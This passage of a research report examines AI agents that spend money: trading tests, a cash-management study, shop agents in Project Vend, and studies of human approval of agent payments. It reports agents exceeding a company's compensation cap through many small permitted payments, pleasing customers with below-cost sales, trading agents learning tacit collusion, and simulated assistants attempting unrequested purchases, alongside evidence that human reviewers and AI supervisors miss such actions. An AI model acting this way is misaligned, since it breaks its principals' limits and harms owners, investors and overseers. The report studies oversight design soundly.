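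Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Rankings also change with the market. *NextFund* (2026) reports that GLM-5.1 led live trading of Chinese shares in the first quarter of 2026 with a 9.76% gain. In the second quarter every model lost money, and Kimi-K2.6 did best.

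*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4%. This is weak evidence of a language model's skill. The account also had a larger fall than SPY during that period, and it used fixed fallback rules, so the gain may not have come from the model.

Myopia is harder still to detect from returns. A far-sighted agent with bad forecasts loses money, while a myopic one that sells protection against crashes may earn a steady profit until a crash comes. Decisions would be better evidence. Researchers could run one model many times on the same prices, telling it in half the runs that the owner needs the money in two weeks and in the other half, in ten years. An agent that traded the same way under both instructions would be ignoring the horizon. Barton and colleagues also prefer choices to profits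 as evidence, because patterns of choice can become clear within a day, while profits take weeks.

### A bank's cash manager that prefers to wait

An agent can also hurt its principal by giving too much weight to the future. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, published a study of an agent that manages a bank's cash during the day. Large payments between banks settle immediately and one at a time, so a bank needs enough money in its account for each one. It can get more from the central bank by pledging assets, but this is costly. It can also delay payments until money comes in.

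Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, gave OpenAI's o3 three written scenarios. In the first, a bank had $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. In all ten runs, o3 held back both $1 payments. It did the same when the researchers scaled the amounts up to a billion dollars or replaced "urgent" with words such as "important".

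The agent stayed cautious even when the urgent payment was very unlikely. It held back the small payments in every run when the chance was between 0.5% and 50%, and in seven of ten runs when it was 0.1%. Let p be the chance of the urgent payment, u the cost of delaying an urgent dollar and d the cost of delaying an ordinary one. If no other money is available, waiting is worthwhile when

10 × p × u > 2 × d

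If delaying an urgent dollar costs the same as delaying an ordinary one, p must be above 20%. If p is 0.1%, delaying the urgent dollar must cost more than 200 times as much. The prompt gave no costs, so we can't say the agent was wrong, but its choice was the opposite of pursuing an immediate reward.

In the second scenario, the bank had $10 and payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It had a 90% chance of receiving $2 in the same period and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the next. In nine of ten runs, the agent sent the $1 payment and held the $2 payment, which Aldasoro and Desai call not fully optimal. If the incoming $2 arrived, the bank could have sent the $2 payment instead and still had $10. If it didn't arrive, sending even $1 left too little for the urgent payment. The agent therefore took the same 10% risk of falling short of $10 as if it had sent the $2 payment,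 but settled a smaller amount, which looks like an execution error.

In the third scenario, the agent decided how much money to obtain at the start of the day at a cost of 1.5%. A $5 payment was waiting, and an urgent $10 payment had a 90% chance of arriving in the second period. The bank would almost certainly receive $5 in each of the first two periods. Delaying the urgent payment cost 1.5%, and any shortfall at the end of the day had to be borrowed at a higher rate. The agent chose $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the others. Its usual choice was a good one, because obtaining $5 has an expected cost of about 8 cents if the final borrowing rate is only slightly above 1.5%, while obtaining $10 costs 15 cents and obtaining nothing would cost more than 20.

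These were short written questions with no real money, but they show that an agent can plan ahead without training on delayed rewards. Aldasoro and Desai contrast the language model with earlier reinforcement-learning agents, which became cautious only after long training on a reward that put a number on every cost. The language model inferred from the wording alone that it should hold money in reserve for an urgent payment.

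Delaying payments may benefit one bank but harm the others, because each bank's outgoing payment is another bank's incoming money. If every agent waits for incoming funds before sending any, payments can stop altogether, which is called gridlock.

### Patient traders that learn to collude

Patience can harm a financial market in a similar way. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several traders know more than others about what an asset is worth. Each informed trader uses Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of every action and updates the estimate after each trade. When these traders trade heavily, they push the price towards the asset's true value and erode their own profit. As a group they earn most if each trades cautiously, but any one of them can earn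 more for a while by trading heavily.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji identify two mechanisms by which simulated traders learned to trade with restraint and earned more than they would have under competition. The traders could not communicate and had not been programmed to cooperate.

In one, traders use the price as a trigger. They can't see one another's orders, but an unusual price suggests that somebody has traded too heavily. The others then trade heavily as well, which cuts everyone's profit for a time. The threat deters cheating only if traders care enough about later profits. Suppose restraint earns each trader $10 a period. Cheating earns $15 once, followed by $6 in every later period. Restraint pays when

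10 / (1 − γ) ≥ 15 + 6γ / (1 − γ)

which means that γ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. A trader with a γ of 0.5 would cheat, and one with a γ of 0.95 would cooperate. The mechanism also needs fairly little random trading by others, because otherwise nobody can tell cheating from chance.

The other mechanism is a shared error in learning. Heavy trading sometimes produces a large loss by bad luck. The algorithm then gives that strategy a low value and stops using it, so it gets no new results to correct the value. If it overrates a strategy, it keeps using it, and later results correct the mistake. Heavy trading therefore tends to disappear, and all the traders end up trading cautiously. This requires no threat or foresight, so shortening the agents' horizon might not stop it.

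These were simple algorithms that learned over many rounds, while the language models in the trading tests had no comparable training in a single market. But agents built on the same model can behave alike without any agreement. On DX Research Group's first platform, where every agent used the same Qwen model, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour.

The extra profit from collusion is long-run value for the agent's owner, but it comes at the expense of other investors, because prices reflect less of what informed traders know. In the example with the $10 profits, an owner who raised γ from 0.5 to 0.95 to stop an agent chasing quick gains would also make it give future profits enough weight to collude.

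## How supervisors and payment limits change an agent's spending

Most of the agents in these experiments spent money without anyone checking their decisions. A supervisor or a spending limit changes how an agent spends but may not reduce the total. At a shop in Anthropic's office, discounts became rarer under a supervising AI agent, but refunds and store credits became more common. In a simulated service department, agents mostly kept to a limit on each payment but still exceeded the limit on total spending. Building the total limit into the payment software stopped the overspending. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether a human approver improves long-run profit.

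### An office shop that sold below cost

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, answered customers on Slack and kept notes on its cash. It was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

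Claudius lost money. When employees started asking for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply because Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also handed out discount codes to customers who asked, let other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away goods including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

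Claudius gave Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Because nearly every customer qualified, the discount was effectively a price cut. An item that cost the shop $8 and had a list price of $10 would sell for $7.50, a loss of 50 cents.

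Selling below cost loses money immediately, so Claudius was not trading later profit for present profit. It also passed up easy profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand just once, from $2.50 to $2.95. Claudius behaved more as if its goal were to please whoever was talking to it. Pleasing customers is also a short-run proxy, because the agent can see their reactions right away, but it is different from maximising the day's takings.

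Anthropic's explanation combines the reward and execution views. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests, and attributes many of its other mistakes to a lack of business tools.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes the same habit in the agents running its seven vending machines at various companies. By August 2025 none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent sold $50 of store credit for $1 during a "happy hour", and agreed to sell one customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000, which it described as capital for growing the business.

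The agent probably failed to treat the credit it sold as a debt. Selling credit comes closer to giving up future income for cash now, since the customer pays first and claims the goods later, but an owner would need a discount factor below 0.02 to accept $1 today for goods worth $50 next period. The agent asked Andon Labs for guidance only after someone questioned the happy hour's finances, and it eventually cancelled the orders.

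### A supervising agent and a change in the kind of concession

Anthropic then gave the shop newer models, better tools and a chief executive, another AI agent nicknamed Seymour Cash. A second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes the results. Anthropic had introduced the CEO agent partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts and free items. The agent set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. In one message, it required its approval for all financial decisions and banned prices with a margin below 50%.

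The table shows how the number of each type of concession changed after the CEO agent started work. The last column gives an example for a $10 item, assuming the customer would otherwise have paid in full.

| Concession | Change in number | What the shop gives up on a $10 item |
|---|---|---|
| Discount of 20% | Down about 80% (all discounts) | $2 |
| Free item | Down by half | $10 |
| Full refund, item not returned | Tripled (all refunds) | $10 |
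| Store credit of $10 | Doubled (all store credits) | $10, once the customer spends it |

The CEO agent approved about 89% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, granting more than 800 and refusing more than 100. Discounts, the obvious problem from the shop's first months, fell sharply, but the CEO agent was willing to grant refunds and credits. This suggests that some of the generosity moved from discounts to refunds and credits, if both agents were still inclined to please customers.

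It doesn't show that the shop gave away more money overall, because Anthropic reports numbers of concessions and not their value. Let D, F, R and C be the dollars that the shop used to give up through discounts, free items, refunds and store credits. If the average size of each concession stayed the same, the total changed by

2R + C − 0.8D − 0.5F

An 80% fall in discounts can accompany either a rise or a fall in total costs. Suppose discounts had originally cost $200 and free items $100. If refunds had cost $80 and credits $60, the new total for all four would be $10 higher than the old one. If refunds and credits had each cost half as much, the new total would be $100 lower than the old one.

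Refunds can also rise for good reasons, since a customer whose order never arrives should get one. The supervisor was only one of many changes Anthropic made over several months, and most of the others could have affected the same figures.

| Other change | What it could explain by itself |
|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | Fewer mistakes in general |
| An inventory system that always shows what each item cost | Fewer sales below cost |
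| Links that collect payment before Claudius places an order | Fewer unpaid orders, but more refunds when an order falls through |
| Required research before quoting a price or delivery time | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
| Better prompts, and customers who had tired of asking for deals | Fewer discounts |
| A second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London | More sales, and so more refunds and credits |

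The timing also makes it less likely that the supervisor was the main cause of the shop's recovery. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. But in August, Andon Labs described a CEO agent that had already worked for months with two other agents, apparently in this shop. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of its CEO. It gives more credit to the required research and to a separate agent that sold custom merchandise. According to The Decoder, that agent's stress balls had a profit margin of more than 40%, but its branded hats sold at a 50% loss.

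Anthropic says that Claudius and the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, shared so many weaknesses because they ran on the same underlying model. One employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead, and Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. A second employee then told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

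A supervisor helps much less when it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose each overlooks one bad deal in five. If their errors were independent, both would overlook only one bad deal in 25. If they always overlooked the same deals, the supervisor would catch none of the ones the agent missed. Anthropic could test how much this matters by running the shop with a supervisor built on another company's model.

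### A limit on each payment does not limit the total

Persuasion can't loosen a fixed limit, but the limit controls only the quantity it measures. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this with a simulated customer who contacts a company five times in one quarter and asks for compensation. Each contact is handled by an agent in a different role (support, retention, billing, service recovery or escalation). Each agent can pay the customer once and can approve up to $20 by itself. Larger payments need approval from a finance agent instructed to refuse by default. The employee handbook also caps compensation at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforces that cap, and agents learn of it only if they search the handbook.

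Three payments of $15 are enough to break the cap:

| Agent | Payment | Within the $20 limit? | Total so far | Within the $40 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | $15 | Yes | $15 | Yes |
| Retention | $15 | Yes | $30 | Yes |
| Billing | $15 | Yes | $45 | No |

If n agents can each make one payment of up to L dollars, the total can reach n × L, which here is 5 × $20 = $100. To keep the total within $40 using only a limit on single payments, the company would have to cut that limit to $8. That would be too low to be useful, because customers in the simulation expect at least $10 to $15, depending on the problem.

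The agents also had immediate reasons to pay. Each role had its own key performance indicator (KPI), such as customer satisfaction or speed. A large enough payment raised the satisfaction score by two points, to a maximum of five, and paying nothing lowered it by one. Agents saw the new score as soon as they closed the case. Looking up earlier payments took six simulated minutes, and the targets allowed only six to ten minutes for the whole case.

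Ten models each ran the simulation three times under mild pressure and three times under strong pressure, for a total of 60 runs. Strong pressure combined tougher instructions, a dashboard showing the consequences of missing targets, and warnings from a manager. The agents exceeded the cap in 48 runs. In 47 of those, several agents together exceeded it through payments each within the $20 limit.

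| | Mild pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs over the $40 cap | 22 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Average total paid to the customer | $62.83 | $71.96 |
| Service completed on time | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Under strong pressure, agents paid about $9 more per customer and checked the payment history less often, but service was no faster. Extra compensation raised the satisfaction score, but only because the researchers had designed the score to rise with compensation.

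Missing information about earlier payments explains only some of this. In 33 of the 48 runs, the agent whose payment broke the cap could already see how much the customer had received. In one run, three agents had paid exactly $40 between them. The billing agent read that total and paid $10 more. The service-recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid another $15.

Most of the 48 agents that broke the cap had not seen the rule. Only six had searched the company's policies, and only one acknowledged the cap. Failing to look for a rule is an execution error, but the time targets also discouraged agents from looking, as the reward view would predict. Ma and colleagues could separate the two causes by stating the cap in every agent's instructions. Agents that still broke it would probably be responding to their scores.

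Better models may help. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra together exceeded the cap through permitted payments in two of six runs for each model, while agents on several other models, including GPT-5.5, did so in every run. Exceeding the cap was overreach because the company had forbidden it, but it may not have reduced long-run value. Paying $65 to keep a customer who will bring in $200 could be a good decision, but the simulation ended too soon to tell.

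### Putting the total limit into the payment software

Ma and colleagues then used AI agents to diagnose the fault and repair the system. The repaired software checks every payment against the customer's total for the quarter, whichever agent makes it. If the customer has already received S dollars, a new payment of x dollars goes through only if

S + x ≤ 40

In the three-payment example, the software would refuse the third $15 payment but would allow one of $10. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs. The researchers tested only that model, but the result should hold for others, because the software enforces the cap whether or not the agent knows about it. An automated audit still found other problems in nine of the 20 runs.

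Another approach is to divide the total in advance. *Token Budgets* (2026) describes software that gives each sub-agent a share of the budget, prevents it from copying that share or using it twice, and returns whatever it doesn't spend. The agents never exceeded the total in 60 tests. The paper's budget covers the cost of running AI models, but the same arithmetic would apply to purchases. Returning unspent money matters because fixed shares can be wasteful. If $40 were split equally among five service agents, a customer who needed $15 from one of them could get only $8, even if the other four had paid nothing.

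### What a person can catch that code and another agent miss

In *AllPath*, Zhang and Li (2026) describe a trading system that divides work among fixed code, an AI agent and a human operator. The system has run since August 2026 with simulated money at live market prices. Code limits the size of each order and the number of trades per day. The agent, which runs on Claude models, reviews its trading every night and can propose changes to its trading rules, but it can't place orders during the review. The operator judges whether the proposals make sense.

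For two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve every change proposed in the nightly review, and approved four and rejected two. Both rejected proposals had passed every check in the code, but were turned down over a disagreement about the market. For the next five weeks, changes from the review took effect without approval, and the agent made 56 of them. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added in that period, typically after about eight days.

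Changes that took effect rose from 1.6 a week to about 11 a week. Human approval probably held the agent back, although market conditions also differed between the two periods. Zhang and Li count decisions, not profits, so the 11 deleted rules may have been making money. The operator was also approving trading rules rather than individual payments, and each rule could trigger many trades.

The operator's most useful discovery, made by looking at the whole system, was that all four live strategies had been marked as drafts for days. As a result, the system wasn't monitoring them and had never activated the orders meant to limit losses. No check in the code had failed, and a person asked only to approve trades would also have missed the problem because the strategies weren't producing any trades.

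Project Vend had a similar gap, because checking purchases didn't protect the shop from bad selling prices. Claudius couldn't make payments directly, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. But a person looking at an order for metal cubes might have seen nothing wrong with it, because the loss depended on the price Claudius would later charge.

### No direct test of human approval and profit

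As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied whether a person approves an AI agent's payments and then measured long-run profit. Zhang and Li know of no earlier published account of a live language-model trading agent running both with and without human approval. Project Vend and Andon Labs' other machines always had people involved, and neither company compared this arrangement with leaving the agents alone.

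The closest evidence comes from the online fashion retailer Zalando, where an algorithm sets discounts and managers can override them by lowering the price further. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) randomly blocked some of these overrides. In their first experiment, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, they targeted only overrides that a formula predicted would do badly, and blocking these raised profits.

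The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue fell, and profit did not change significantly. But overrides that the formula had rated highly increased profits. The managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm couldn't observe, but they also set the same discount in every country, even where demand differed.

These results only partly support the approval view, because human judgement helped with some products and hurt with others. They also concern a specialised pricing algorithm, not a language model that spends money. Zalando's managers chose which prices to change, whereas a person who approves every payment must respond to whatever the agent proposes.

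Human control can also affect people outside the firm. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants in a laboratory market chose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control of its decisions. Giving people that choice greatly weakened the algorithms' tendency to raise market prices, and sometimes reversed it. Lower prices help customers but may reduce the firms' profits.

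A direct test could use a simulated shop whose customers remember how the agent treated them. Researchers would run the same model with the same tools and instructions under four conditions: no supervision, an AI supervisor, a limit on total spending, and a person who approves each payment. At the end, they would measure the value of the business as well as its cash.

Comparing runs with and without human approvers would take many hours of the approvers' time. If profit varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20% of its average, each condition would need about 32 runs for a 10% difference in profit to be twice its standard error. With 1,000 payments per run and 20 seconds of attention per payment, the approvers would need about 178 hours, and fatigue might change their decisions during that time.

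## What people do when asked to approve each transaction

Most people want an agent to ask before it spends their money. In a survey of 25,590 people cited in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), 74% said they would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. Yet when agents ask, people often approve purchases they never requested. In one large test of a coding agent, people missed most of the dangerous actions.

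### Three ways to give permission

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one day of travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and seven were overreach. Three actions involved payments: a $35 ride to the airport, which the user needed, and $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, which nobody had requested. The other overreach included reading bank transactions and posting publicly about the trip.

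One group approved or refused every action. For another group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant. The last group wrote rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions that no rule covered ran automatically.

| | Person approves each action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
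|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approved the $12 insurance when asked | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| All overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

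User-written rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because they usually left the decision to a person. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The two unrequested purchases would have cost $37 together. On average, participants who were asked to approve every action let through about $12, those with a reviewing model about $16, and those with their own rules at least $20. The model referred all seven overreach actions to participants, so a person had seen every one that went ahead in that group. Refusing everything the model referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also cancelled the airport ride and two deletions that the user needed.

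Yan registered the comparison of the three groups in advance. After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the group with a reviewing model. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

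Three of the analyses were exploratory: which rules people chose, how each action came to go ahead, and how often people approved overreach requests. The approval rates also cover different sets of requests. For example, someone who had chosen "never" for spending would probably have refused the lounge pass, but didn't see the request. This can't explain the whole difference, because the last row of the table counts every overreach action, including those the rules blocked automatically.

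It is unclear why people approved more after writing rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, or the details of a request may have changed their minds. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" for a kind of overreach later received a request for it under an "ask" rule. They approved 24 of these requests.

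Some of those approvals may have been sensible. If the insurance covered a $400 trip, it would be worth $12 to anyone with more than a 3% chance of losing the whole cost. Participants also weren't spending their own money, so they may have approved charges more readily than they would with a real card. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well an approval system protects people.

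### Approval fatigue

Eighteen requests are probably too few to cause much approval fatigue, and the people who received the most requests in Yan's experiment approved the least overreach. The best measurements of longer sessions come from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of its agent's requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are routine.

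Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 requests sooner and been less careful from the start. Even early in a session, about 83% missed the danger, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to promote an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

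*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for fatigue in real work by following 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first.

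Better code from the agents could explain both the rise in approvals and the fall in comments, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. That suggests habit, but reviewers with good reason to trust the agents might have behaved the same way.

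Some people stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the requests didn't make the effects clear. A broker's customer who tires of confirming trades can also turn confirmation off.

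### A model of a reviewer who tires

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can make them miss more of the important ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, called their capacity, and then gets worse with each one. If n is the number of reviews so far and C is the capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

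reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

once n exceeds C. With a capacity of 25, the thirtieth review is 90% reliable and the fiftieth is 50% reliable. From the sixty-fifth onwards, reliability stays at 20%.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Software gives each action a risk score and refers those above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through if the software doesn't refer it or the reviewer misses it. The table shows how many dangerous actions get through at the best referral rate and when the software refers everything.

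| Reviewer's capacity | Best referral rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, referring all 125 actions to the reviewer lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones, compared with about 35 at the best referral rate. At the best rate, the reviewer sees 80 actions. Weighted by reliability, those 80 reviews are worth about 52 perfect ones and all 125 are worth about 61, so the last 45 add only about 9. Many of the extra requests are for safe actions, and reviewing them leaves the reviewer more tired when a dangerous one arrives.

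Turan simulated the review of coding actions, choosing the rate of decline and the 20% minimum instead of estimating them from real reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages probably overstate how well a fresh reviewer performs, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

The reviewer in the model also never rests. If a night's sleep restored full attention, someone with a capacity of 25 who approved 20 trades a day would never tire. Even at its worst, referring everything is better than referring nothing, because without any review all the dangerous actions would go through. The model supports selective approval only if the referral rule picks out the right payments. Fewer requests may also not be enough to make people careful. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote rules saw fewer requests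 than those asked to approve every action, but approved more of the overreach.

### People prefer an adviser they can overrule

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting good proposals. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied this in a bargaining game with 243 people in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips whose value to them was private. Players took turns proposing swaps, and a swap needed another player's consent. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model:

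- An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A Coach commented on the move the player had planned.
- A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could also make any move without help. The Advisor is the closest of the three to per-transaction approval, because the model proposes and the person decides. 44% of participants said they would choose the Advisor for another game, 19% the Delegate, 15% the Coach and 21% no AI.

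The groups gained most with the Delegate. In an earlier study without AI, groups achieved about 54% of the maximum gain from trading. Access to the Delegate was associated with an increase of 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the Advisor and 2.6 for the Coach. The evidence for the Delegate's advantage is suggestive at best, with a p-value of 0.033 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.10 afterwards.

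Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players with the Advisor or Coach often changed or ignored good suggestions and returned to cautious trades such as one chip for one chip. The results only partly fit this explanation. Among completed trades that began with an AI-assisted offer, the joint gain was nearly as high with the Advisor as with the Delegate (3.20 against 3.29). The gap was larger for trades that people proposed without help (2.68 against 3.11). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's offers improved trading for everyone, including players who weren't using it at the time.

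Time pressure may also have mattered. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the model used about 11 seconds of that to respond, which left people less time to consider the Advisor's recommendation. The Delegate needed no further decision from them. A manager who can think about an order overnight might reject fewer good orders.

The experiment still shows why people's preference for control is weak evidence that control benefits them. Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal also failed to notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices. But the Delegate did well partly because its model was good at this game. If the agent had been as easily persuaded as the one in Anthropic's office shop, a person who rejected many of its proposals could have saved money.

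### What one payment leaves out

Even a rested and careful reviewer may be unable to judge long-run value from one payment. Suppose an agent asks to buy a $60 office printer that takes $45 cartridges, when a $140 printer takes $15 cartridges. If the office will use ten cartridges, the first printer costs $510 in total and the second costs $290. The first looks like a bargain to the reviewer because the approval screen shows only the printer and its $60 price.

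Each later request for a $45 cartridge also looks reasonable, because refusing it would leave the office unable to print. The person can have a sensible reason to approve each of the 11 payments and still lose $220. To prevent this, they would need to see the alternative printer, the price of its cartridges and how many the office expects to use, none of which is included in the payment.

More context helps people notice when an action breaks the user's limits. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests in email, document and procurement tasks. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from supplier invoices. The agent asks to send the auditor an ordinary-looking file, but it has already copied the full invoice details into it. The recipient is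 correct, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by seeing the agent's earlier actions.

Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's limits and a full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
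| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from extra information, which also more than doubled the time per decision. Stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The study was exploratory, with only 20 people per version. All of its unsafe requests broke a limit that the user had stated, which buying the $60 printer does not do. A good approval screen for the printer would have to show a forecast of later costs, and somebody would have to check that forecast.

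Reviewing a whole plan may give people more useful information than reviewing its steps. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans its coding agent proposed, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those users may have wanted a different plan, so the gap doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught. In the printer example, though, a plan for the year's printing costs would contain the figures that the separate payments leave out.

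### Records that show whether review is real

A log can show that a person approved every payment without showing whether they checked any of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that firms classify an agent by what its reviewers do. If the log shows that people accept requests by reflex, the agent would count as more autonomous, even if its settings require approval for every important action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that firms set a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the firm would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

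Both works recommend tracking how long people take, how often they refuse or override the agent, and whether they catch errors the firm has planted. Hsu and colleagues add edits, and Mitchell and colleagues add requests for further information, though any of these measures can be misleading.

| Record | Sign of weak review | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each request | Time falls while the payments stay just as complex | The reviewer has become more skilled |
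| Edits and questions | The reviewer stops changing orders or asking for evidence, even for large payments | The agent now supplies better orders and evidence |
| Rejections | The reviewer accepts almost everything | The agent rarely makes mistakes |
| Planted errors | The reviewer approves payments that the firm knows are bad | The planted errors were unusually hard to spot |

Firms need to measure how long a person has a request open, not how long they take to answer it. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the number of comments fell. The code probably spent most of the extra time waiting in a queue. A manager who saw only the longer times might have thought people were reviewing more carefully.

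Planted errors are the most informative record because the firm knows the right answer. Let e be the share of the agent's payments that are bad and c the share of bad payments that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer never refuses a good payment,

rejection rate = e × c

A rejection rate of 3% could mean that 3% of payments are bad and the reviewer catches them all, or that 20% are bad and the reviewer catches only 15% of those. If the firm plants 100 bad payments, with software ready to stop the money from leaving, and the reviewer rejects 60, then the reviewer catches about 60% of bad payments. Combined with the 3% rejection rate, this implies that about 5% of the agent's payments are bad and that about 2% of its payments are bad ones that get through. With only 20 planted payments, the estimated catch rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, too large to detect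 a modest decline.

This calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Reid and colleagues also suggest using cases from past work. The firm has people judge these cases with plenty of time, then checks how many of the same errors reviewers catch under their normal workload. The difference shows how much the workload weakens review.

Measurement can also change what reviewers do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these records are a form of workplace surveillance and that any measure can fail once people have a reason to improve their score. Reviewers can leave a request open during lunch if their manager tracks review time, or refuse good payments if their manager counts rejections. Planted errors are harder to game if reviewers can't recognise them.

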